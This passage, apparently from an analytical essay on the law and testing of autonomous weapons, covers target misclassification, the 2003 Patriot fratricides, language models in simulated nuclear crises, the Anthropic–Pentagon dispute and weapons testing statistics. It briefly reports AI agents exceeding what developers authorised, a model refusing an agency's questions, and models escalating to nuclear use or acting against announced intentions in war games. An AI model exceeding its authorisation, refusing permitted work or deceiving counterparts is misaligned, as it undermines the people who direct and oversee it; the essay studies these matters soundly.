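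Different duties apply to scatter and misclassification, although the articles examined here contain no separate rules for them. If a stray shell hits a truck, the harm is incidental because the gunners have verified their target. The commander must choose means that minimise such harm and must not fire if he expects it to be excessive. If the shells scatter so widely that nobody can direct them at the launcher, Article 51(4)(b) forbids the attack. When a classifier mistakes a truck for a launcher, the truck is itself the object struck, so the duty to verify comes first. Military advantage can still affect how much checking is feasible and how much doubt is tolerable, but the value of a launcher elsewhere does not justify striking an object that the attacker had no adequate reason to think was military.

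This does not mean the law is always stricter about autonomous weapons. Gunners can also fire at the wrong object because of a bad report, and must then answer for how they verified the report. Conversely, a munition can correctly identify a launcher but miss it and hit a nearby truck, which is ordinary scatter.

The trucks in the valley also differ from the cleaners in Wood's command centre because they are not inside a military objective. To count harm to them as incidental, the commander would have to treat the valley's launchers as a single objective spread over the whole search area. That is close to the zone-based reasoning that the appeals chamber rejected in the Milošević case.

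Precautions are also harder to take with the launcher-hunting weapon than with shells. Civilians can reduce the danger from shells by moving away from a known target, and an attacker can warn them to do so. A warning about the launcher-hunting weapon would have to cover everywhere it might search, and drivers would not know which features of their trucks to change to avoid being mistaken for launchers.

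### Targets whose status changes

A combatant who was correctly identified as a target may become protected before the strike. Article 41 of the protocol forbids attacks on people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The rule applies when the attacker recognises, or should recognise, that a person is in one of these situations. A rifleman makes that judgment as he fires, but someone who activates an anti-personnel weapon two hours before it strikes cannot judge whether a soldier it has not yet found will have surrendered by then.

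Signs that a soldier is wounded or surrendering also vary. The ICRC mentions wounded soldiers who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to surrender and receive medical care. An autonomous weapon might misclassify that movement as an advance. The ICRC considers this a further reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people. On Sari's reasoning, legality depends on performance, so a weapon that could recognise surrender well enough might be lawful to use. But a 2% error rate would be a poor guide here as well, because if most of a test's examples were soldiers who were still fighting, a weapon could score well overall while failing to recognise nearly everyone who surrendered.

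Equipment can also change status, though less often, for example when a crew abandons a launcher or the attacker's own side captures it. According to its manufacturer, the Harpy aborts its attack if the radar stops emitting, so the crew can in effect withdraw from danger by switching the radar off. A munition that recognises launchers by their outline gets no equivalent signal, because abandoning a launcher does not change its outline.

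The duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack has little effect unless someone can see that circumstances have changed and stop the weapon. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may therefore require an army to choose a weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not. It also argues that a self-deactivation timer is not enough by itself, because it would not stop the weapon if someone surrendered before the time ran out.

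Limits on area and time reduce what the commander has to foresee. Halving the radius of a circular search area cuts its size to a quarter and, if trucks are spread evenly, cuts the expected number of wrong strikes to a quarter as well. But if launchers are also spread evenly, the share of strikes that are wrong stays the same. To lower that share, the commander must choose an area where launchers are common and trucks are scarce, which requires some knowledge of where both are.

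A time limit keeps that knowledge current. Suppose the quiet valley has its ten launchers and five ordinary trucks at dawn, and 20 new trucks then arrive every hour. After one hour the weapon will have encountered 25 trucks, with 0.5 wrong strikes expected. After ten hours it will have encountered 205, with 4.1 expected. For a one-hour flight the commander can rely largely on what his scouts saw that morning, but for a ten-hour flight he would need a forecast of the day's traffic, because an assessment made at dawn would be badly out of date by noon. Bruun and colleagues report that states hold different views on how far in advance users can or must make these assessments.

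## How learning systems have behaved outside their tests

A commander who relies on a test score assumes that the weapon will behave in combat much as it did on the range. Official inquiries into Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, show in detail how that assumption can fail. Engineers wrote Patriot's targeting rules by hand, so machine learning did not cause its failures. Claims about weapons with learned software are often harder to check, because knowing that a weapon was on a battlefield is not enough to tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

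### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The job of Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none harmed coalition forces. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

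The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence of events. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's crew saw one on their screen, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge to the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, killing both people on board the Tornado.

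The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found many contributory factors. The programmed description covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought it should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's IFF had passed a ground check but had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of what was in the air. The procedures for returning aircraft did not allow for the Patriots' positions. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

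The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. Less is public about this case because the full American reports are classified. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a US Army Research Laboratory assessment of both shootings. (MANPRINT is the army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and operators' training did not warn them about it.

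Exercises and tests in the region had already shown that the IFF system positively identified too few aircraft, according to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board had seen the same result in many training exercises and wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem.

The setting made these errors much more serious. Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missiles appeared among about 41,000 coalition flights. American batteries fired on 11 targets, two of them by mistake, so 18% of their engagements were errors. Measured against all coalition flights, the error rate was one in 20,500, which would look excellent in a test report. With only nine real missiles, keeping mistakes to 1% of engagements would have required mistakenly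 firing on no more than about one friendly flight in 450,000.

A crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, so by the usual definition the strike was not autonomous. But the crew's approval was a weak safeguard, because they had little to go on beyond the computer's classification and the missing IFF reply, and the army had trained them to trust the system. Hawley quotes investigators who described a culture of "trusting the system without question", which Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged. He warns against blaming the operators for following their training. The army had drilled them in routines but given them little practice in judging confusing situations, and it often put inexperienced people in key positions.

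After the shootings, the army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually. It also urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", which probably meant batteries working apart from their headquarters, like the one that shot down the Tornado. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

Patriot's rules suited one setting but failed in another, which is distribution shift without any machine learning. Investigators could at least read the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and see that they were too broad. If Patriot had used a learned classifier, investigators could have recovered the radar data and the classifier's score, but they would have had no written rule to examine.

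### Learned targeting in the field

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with AI or uncrewed capabilities and classify 14 as deployed, based on public information from 2019 to 2024. The deployed systems include Russia's Lancet, Ukraine's Saker Scout quadcopter and Turkey's Kargu, a loitering munition. The researchers write that the risks of AI weapons are "already visible in deployed systems". But their examples of misidentified targets are hypothetical, and the list contains no error rates.

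An army may also deploy a weapon thousands of times without once using its autonomous mode. The same researchers point out that a loitering munition may switch between a mode in which a person authorises the strike and one in which software carries it out. A video of the explosion would not show which mode was used. The researchers are also cautious about THeMIS, an Estonian ground vehicle used in Ukraine, which they say navigates by itself and "potentially" selects targets.

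Drones in Ukraine often use machine vision only to follow a target that a pilot has chosen. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the video feed, and software then steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link during the last part of the flight. A simple version stores the patch of the image that contains the vehicle, finds the closest match in each new frame, and steers to keep that match in the centre. The software can lose the vehicle behind smoke or lock on to a similar one nearby.

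Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because a person has selected the target. A high hit rate therefore shows that the drone can follow an object through movement and jamming, but not how often a classifier searching the same road would choose the right object. If the pilot mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, a perfect tracker will hit the bus, and the strike will count as a success unless someone checks what the vehicle was.

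The much-repeated claim that the Kargu has already killed people autonomously goes back to a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. The panel wrote that drones and loitering munitions, among them the Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating forces, and that the munitions could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu had killed anyone while selecting its own targets. The report is evidence that the weapon was in Libya and of what the panel believed it could do, but not of how well its software chose targets.

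The same difficulty affects later cases. Anews noted in November 2026 that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in individual attacks. The best evidence would be the weapon's record of its mode, the image it fired on and the score it gave that image. But a loitering munition destroys its computer when it strikes, so the record survives only if the munition has already transmitted it. Jamming, one of the main reasons for letting a drone finish an attack alone, also stops the drone from transmitting that record.

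### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can test language models under changed conditions much more easily, because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times. The results are relevant to tools that advise commanders but provide little evidence about a munition's image classifier.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise an American president during a confrontation with China over Taiwan. The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list of options. The researchers ran 20 simulations for each model. In each simulation, they collected 20 answers to an identical prompt and compared all 190 pairs.

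The researchers compared pairs of answers using a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They subtracted the result from 1, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. They calibrated this scale on ordinary questions and answers. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning, and all five models showed more inconsistency than rewording alone would explain.

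Two answers can receive a high score without contradicting each other. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, among the highest values. The first recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline to the other side and $200 million for automated ship defences. The plans differ, but both are cautious, and a president might sensibly follow parts of each.

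The researchers also varied the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Lower temperatures made answers more consistent, but even at 0.2 the answers differed more than the researchers would expect of answers with the same meaning. They then set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models they tested this way, rewording caused about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2. Two officers who describe the same crisis in different words may therefore get different advice, even with random sampling turned off.

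All five models are now old, and the main experiments used a single crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 151 scenarios, expanded to 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, at a temperature of 1, with the options in random order. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

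| Model | All five answers agree | Answers mix nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Overall agreement can be as low as 43% even when a model's answers are fairly consistent. If a model gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt, all five answers would agree in only about 44% of cases (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). The right-hand column is more troubling because, for about a quarter of the escalation prompts, whether the recommendation involved nuclear weapons depended on the run. Most of these recommendations were threats, since no model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers.

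Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of them. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the advice was for North Korea and 10% when it was for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ and some states threaten early nuclear use.

This study cannot show whether newer models are more consistent than those of 2024, because choosing from five options is a different task from writing a plan. Multiple choice also excludes responses a real adviser might give, such as asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and 39% of other answers.

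A model may also behave steadily in one kind of situation and quite differently in another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Every turn, each side announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 450 marked the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 marked all-out nuclear war.

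In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was passive. The median of its highest action per game was 175, and it lost all four games against the other models. In the eight games with a deadline, the median rose to 900, and GPT-5.2 won six and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. The open-ended games alone would have been a poor guide to this behavior, and its opponents also predicted it badly. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened and forecast a conventional attack, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one.

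The experiment is small, and Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Three attacks reached all-out nuclear war, but two did so because a rule meant to simulate accidents occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a wider nuclear campaign, respectively.

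This kind of changed behaviour also occurs outside games. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test went beyond what their developers had authorised.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The reliability of language models came into public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to allow its model Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) was already using Claude extensively, for purposes including intelligence analysis and simulation. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI systems were not reliable enough for them. This objection could lapse if the systems improved, unlike the argument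 that no machine should decide to kill a person.

The Pentagon offered new contract wording, but Anthropic said it made "virtually no progress" on either point, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Common Dreams reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, had said before Amodei's statement that the department wanted to use the model "for all lawful purposes" and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a part in operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

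On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws. The company challenged both decisions. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company on one of them, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson confirming that the department has stopped using the company's products. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

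The department's case in Washington also concerned unpredictable behaviour. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government showed Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The court had to decide only whether the secretary's concern was reasonable, so its ruling does not establish that Claude is unreliable in combat.

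Anthropic feared that a weapon running on its model would strike when it should not, while the department feared that the model would refuse a lawful task. With a simple classifier, raising the threshold for a strike makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Neither fear measures how often the error would occur. A manufacturer's warning about its own product deserves some weight, particularly when it loses the manufacturer a customer, but a commander cannot learn from it how often the product would choose the wrong target.

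### Comparing machines with people

Defenders of existing law point out that people misidentify targets too. In one example from the Defense Science Board's review of 2003, US aircrew fired on a Patriot battery that they believed to be an enemy missile system. An error rate can't be calculated from this one mistake, because that would also require counting the times aircrew examined a possible target and correctly left it alone, and decisions not to shoot seldom leave a record.

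An error rate can vary greatly depending on what is counted. Patriot's two mistaken shots amount to 18% of engagements or one in 20,500 flights, a difference of more than 3,700 times. If one researcher reported soldiers' mistakes per shot and another reported a machine's mistakes per object examined, the machine would look far safer even if the two performed equally well. Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise rate. Even if they were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

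The 18% also doesn't measure the computer alone. In the Tornado case, the software misclassified the aircraft, but the crew fired, and waiting would probably have prevented the mistake. An analyst could reasonably count this as a machine error, a human error or both. Removing the crew would not have helped if the software had fired on the same classification, but a crew without the software would have had to identify a fast aircraft at night from raw radar data.

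Investigators also learn more about some mistakes than others. After the Tornado was lost, the British board examined the wreckage and the aircraft's data recorder and took statements from both countries' personnel. Investigators are unlikely to examine a lorry destroyed behind enemy lines as thoroughly. Official records therefore probably understate how often both pilots and machines hit civilians, and not necessarily by the same amount.

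Payne describes a study that partially compares language models with people. The 2024 study, led by Max Lamparth, found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, partly because experts disagree so much that a fair sample would have to be large. Without human answers, it is unclear whether agreement on 43% of prompts is poor, since an officer asked the same question on five different days might also be inconsistent.

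The evidence from 2003 and from these simulations does not support a fair comparison between soldiers and learned weapons. A fair trial would have both identify the same military and civilian vehicles, at the same distance and in the same weather. It would count the enemies each missed as well as the civilians each would have struck, because a weapon that never fires makes no mistaken strikes. It would also have to give unsure soldiers the options they normally have, such as calling headquarters or waiting for the vehicle to come closer. The trial could not reproduce the fear and exhaustion of combat, so it would probably make the soldiers look more reliable than they are in war.

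## What testing and legal review can establish before use

Rare mistakes are hard to measure, both in a fair trial of machines against soldiers and in the tests used to approve a weapon, because catching them takes many encounters. Frequent failures show up quickly, but testers need thousands of successes to show that a weapon fails rarely. Those successes are evidence only about the version they tested, in the conditions they chose.

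### Counting trials

Suppose testers show a munition one civilian vehicle at a time and record a failure whenever its software would have ordered a strike. If it fails with probability *p* each time and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of one in 1,000, *n* is 2,995. For one in 10,000 it is 29,956. If the munition passes that many trials without a single failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below *p*. They mean that a munition with a failure rate of *p* or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. (A handy approximation is that *n* trials without a failure put the rate below 3/*n*.)

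At 20 trials a day, 29,956 trials would take more than four years. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740. Weapons that meet the limit can also fail the test. A munition with a true failure rate of one in 2,000, half the limit, would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of roughly one in 28,000.

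Trials that look separate may not be independent. Photographing ten buses from 300 angles each produces 3,000 pictures, but if the classifier's mistakes depend on the bus and hardly at all on the angle, the testers have in effect run ten trials. If the classifier gets all ten right, they can conclude only that it misidentifies fewer than about 26% of buses.

### Two assumptions that war breaks

The formula assumes that the army will use the same system the testers tried, and that the testers drew their trials at random from the conditions the weapon will meet.

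Software updates violate the first assumption. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the weapons' sensors stop recognising the tanks, and the army has to update the software, perhaps within hours. The updated classifier scores camera frames differently, so strictly its count of successful trials goes back to zero. A force that issued an update every week would need about 430 trials a day to re-establish a failure rate below one in 1,000. Testers can rerun old trials on recorded pictures in minutes. But engineers who know which pictures are in the test may tune the software to them, and then the pictures are no longer a fair sample.

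US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior reviews, and it also requires new testing when a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, to check that its safety features still work. It does not set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate.

The second assumption fails under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in the trials. Suppose that 99% of the vehicles the weapon encounters resemble those it was tested on, and that nobody knows how it will treat the other 1%. After 2,995 successes, testers can put its overall failure rate below about 1.1% (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01). Ten times as much testing, with 29,956 successes, lowers that limit only to about 1.01%, because the untested 1% accounts for nearly all of the remaining uncertainty.

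A long test record is good evidence about a fixed weapon in a stable setting. For a munition that searches for vehicles to attack near a front line, engineers need to supplement testing with other methods. They can use simulation, mathematical proof, and simple limits that override the learned software, though each is only a partial remedy.

### Simulation

A computer can run 29,956 simulated trials overnight, and engineers can include blizzards, smoke and children on the road without endangering anyone. These runs establish the failure rate in the simulator. To see what they imply about the real weapon, imagine that every real encounter has a simulated twin. If the weapon fails in the real encounter, either it also fails in the twin or the two come out differently. Therefore

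real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of disagreement

More simulated runs reduce only the uncertainty about the failure rate in simulation. To show that real and simulated encounters disagree less than once in 1,000 times, testers would need 2,995 matched pairs without a disagreement. Each pair includes a real trial, so the simulation would not save any field trials.

Simulation is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If a simulated munition dives at a bus in fog, testers can check whether the fault is real by using an actual bus and sensor in fog. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a simulator for this kind of work. It is meant to let the US Air Force quickly discover what learned agents can and cannot do in a range of air combat situations, because flying them in a real fighter is too expensive and slow.

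### Proofs about a network

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. For example, a weapon might use a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and strike if the network's score exceeds 0.5. One unit computes the larger of 0 and *a* − *b*, another computes the larger of 0 and *b* − *a*, and the score is their sum. Because *a* and *b* differ by at most 0.2, neither unit's output can exceed 0.2. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.4, and no input in this range can trigger a strike.

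If the threshold were 0.3, this quick method would fail because its upper limit of 0.4 is too high. The score never exceeds 0.2, since the two units cannot both be above zero at once, but proving this requires accounting for every combination of units being on or off. Two units have four combinations, while 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number. Software can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but exact proofs are still practical mainly for small networks. For large image classifiers, engineers usually prove only that very small changes to a given picture cannot alter the result.

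The main difficulty is that a proof needs an exact description of the inputs it covers, and faster computers would not remove it. Engineers can specify "every picture that differs from this one by at most two grey levels in each pixel" but not "every picture of a bus", which is largely why they train a network to recognise buses. Proofs about 10,000 pictures of buses and slight variations on them still cover only a sample of possible bus pictures, and a small movement of the camera may change many pixels by more than two levels. Proof therefore suits networks with a few well-measured inputs, such as the height and speed of an aircraft, much better than it suits target recognition.

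### Limits that override the learned part

Engineers can also leave the network unexamined and put a simple program between it and the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built such a program for the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Several times a second or faster, a program of this type predicts where the aircraft would go if it began a safe backup manoeuvre at once. In this case the manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. From the predicted path the program calculates *h*, the smallest margin the aircraft would have from any limit, and then mixes two commands:

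command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

Far inside the limits, *h* is large, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the boundary, *h* is 0, *λ* is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. The constant *β* sets how early the program starts to intervene. A theorem guarantees that the modelled aircraft will stay within its limits whatever the pilot does, provided the commands meet a technical condition on how abruptly they may vary. The guarantee holds whether the commands come from a person or a neural network, so engineers can prove something about the whole aircraft without understanding the learned part.

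In September 2024 Singletary and colleagues tested the program over five flights and 14 test points, with a human pilot deliberately trying to break the limits. In one test the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet although the pilot tried to fly through both limits. In another, the aircraft exceeded its 4 g load limit by a fraction of a g. This could not happen in the mathematical model, where the load follows the command with a simple lag and never overshoots. The model also treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, which is reasonable when the excess is so small, but the guarantee proved for the model held only approximately for the aircraft.

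Those flights had a human at the controls. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier combined a related override with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for good results. The network flew a simulation of the X-62A derived from flight data.

The obvious limits for a munition are on area, time and number of strikes. Each requires a quantity that the weapon can measure without the network. For example, an override can keep the weapon inside a set area, provided that jamming or false satellite signals do not corrupt its position readings. It cannot enforce a ban on striking buses, because only the network can recognise a bus. The weapon also needs a safe action to take when the override takes control. An aircraft can turn round, but a munition two seconds from impact may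 be unable to divert to a place where it would do no harm.

### The X-62A

The X-62A programme combined simulation, flight trials and overrides. Air Combat Evolution is a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its AI agents went from flying simulated F-16s to flying a real one in under three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The first campaign consisted of 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. DARPA's agents practised dogfighting and agents from the air force's laboratory fought at longer range, all against simulated opponents.

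Engineers had trained the agents in simulation, and an official told the air force's press office that flying them was critical "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". The team could swap agents in minutes, and could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that engineers sometimes uploaded new software while the aircraft was in the air.

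DARPA's project made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 (DefenseScoop, 2024). According to the official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

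The 21 flights are very weak evidence of a low failure rate. Even if none had needed an intervention, the formula would only put the rate of interventions below about 13% per flight. The team also changed nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight on average, so the flights did not all test the same system. The dogfights did show that a careful team can test non-deterministic AI safely. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the project, told Defense News that the purpose was to demonstrate that "we can safely test these AI agents". Kohler writes that the dogfights proved that such AI can be used safely in aerospace, which is a broader claim than the flights support. Much of the safety came from the people in the cockpit, a safeguard that a loitering munition lacks.

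The flights also revealed little about the AI's ability to choose targets. Officials declined to say how often it beat the human pilot, but even winning every time would not have shown that it could tell a fighter from an airliner. In 2025 *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed what the X-62A still left out: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and any mission other than air combat.

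The air force has since begun to fill the first of these gaps. *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (The Aviationist, December 2025) reported that the aircraft would get an advanced radar and better integration of its sensors. In April 2026, before the radar arrived, an AI agent steered the X-62A to intercept another aircraft, using live data from an infrared sensor. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes this test and a parallel one, in which the team installed an outside developer's agent and tried stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set. The team finished all ground testing for both within three months.

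Intercepting an aircraft from infrared data is closer to what an autonomous weapon does than flying against an opponent whose position the software already has. But it tests only finding and following, and Kohler does not report the number of attempts or failures. The air force would have to test the agent with several aircraft in the air at once, including some it must not intercept, to learn how often it would pick the wrong one.

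### What Article 36 asks of a reviewer

Test results are among the evidence for the weapons review that Article 36 requires. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that the duty to review begins when a state first studies a weapon and continues through development, purchase and adoption, although an early review can be brief. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. They must check it against all the international law that binds their state, including human rights and environmental law, but do not have to judge whether it is efficient or ethical.

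Article 36 prescribes no procedure for the review, so a standing committee, a single official, or even a commander with a legal adviser can do it. A state that buys a weapon has to review it itself rather than rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. This matters more for a machine-learning system than for a rifle, because the seller may be the only party that has seen the training data. A buyer without access to that data would have to run its own trials.

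More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 states known to conduct legal reviews of new weapons. Australia published a guide to its reviews in 2024, Britain has described its own, and the Netherlands and Switzerland have explained theirs in a joint paper. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both review new weapons. The American government does so as policy and denies that customary law requires it. Most reviews are classified, so other states may conduct them in secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether a review was thorough or only a formality.

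American reviewers first ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. McKee and Colclough take these questions from the Pentagon's law of war manual. None of them is about how often the weapon makes mistakes, so a munition that strikes 2% of the civilian lorries it meets could pass all three. Its error rate matters mainly at the next stage, when the lawyers consider restrictions on its use and may recommend training or rules of engagement.

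Buchan thinks this second stage is where reviews of AI can be most useful. He imagines an uncrewed armed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders. This is sensible because it keeps the weapon in the conditions in which it was tested, but it works only if the testers recorded those conditions in enough detail and commanders can recognise them. Commanders can easily check the weather, but not whether vehicles resemble those in the training pictures.

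### Evidence about a system nobody can read

A good test score may be the only evidence a reviewer has about a neural network. Buchan warns that without a sound technical explanation, compliance may be "more luck than judgement". He wants technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the weapon to defensive use or stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If these restrictions would not be enough, the reviewer should reject the weapon.

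A weapon is unlikely to pass 3,000 well-chosen trials by luck, even if nobody can explain the result. Without an explanation, though, the reviewer lacks a reason to expect the same performance somewhere new. The reviewer therefore needs fuller evidence about the trials of an opaque system than about those of a weapon whose mechanism can be inspected. He would need to know how many different vehicles the testers used, in what weather and on what ground, and which civilian objects came closest to triggering a strike. He would want the failures listed individually as well as averaged, since 20 wrong strikes on 20 kinds of lorry would justify different restrictions from 20 wrong strikes on lorries with drilling rigs. He would also need results from a team that tried to fool the weapon, and a record of the exact software version tested.

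Explanation tools might supply some of what is missing. They may list the factors that most influenced an output, or highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most. When Salmanowitz (2018) wrote *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, DARPA was funding a large programme to develop such tools. She recognised that they would not improve a weapon's ability to distinguish civilians from combatants, but hoped they would show the limits of that ability. Lawyers could then argue about whether a weapon was accurate enough instead of whether anyone could predict it. She also suggested that a weapon might fire only if its explanation met certain criteria.

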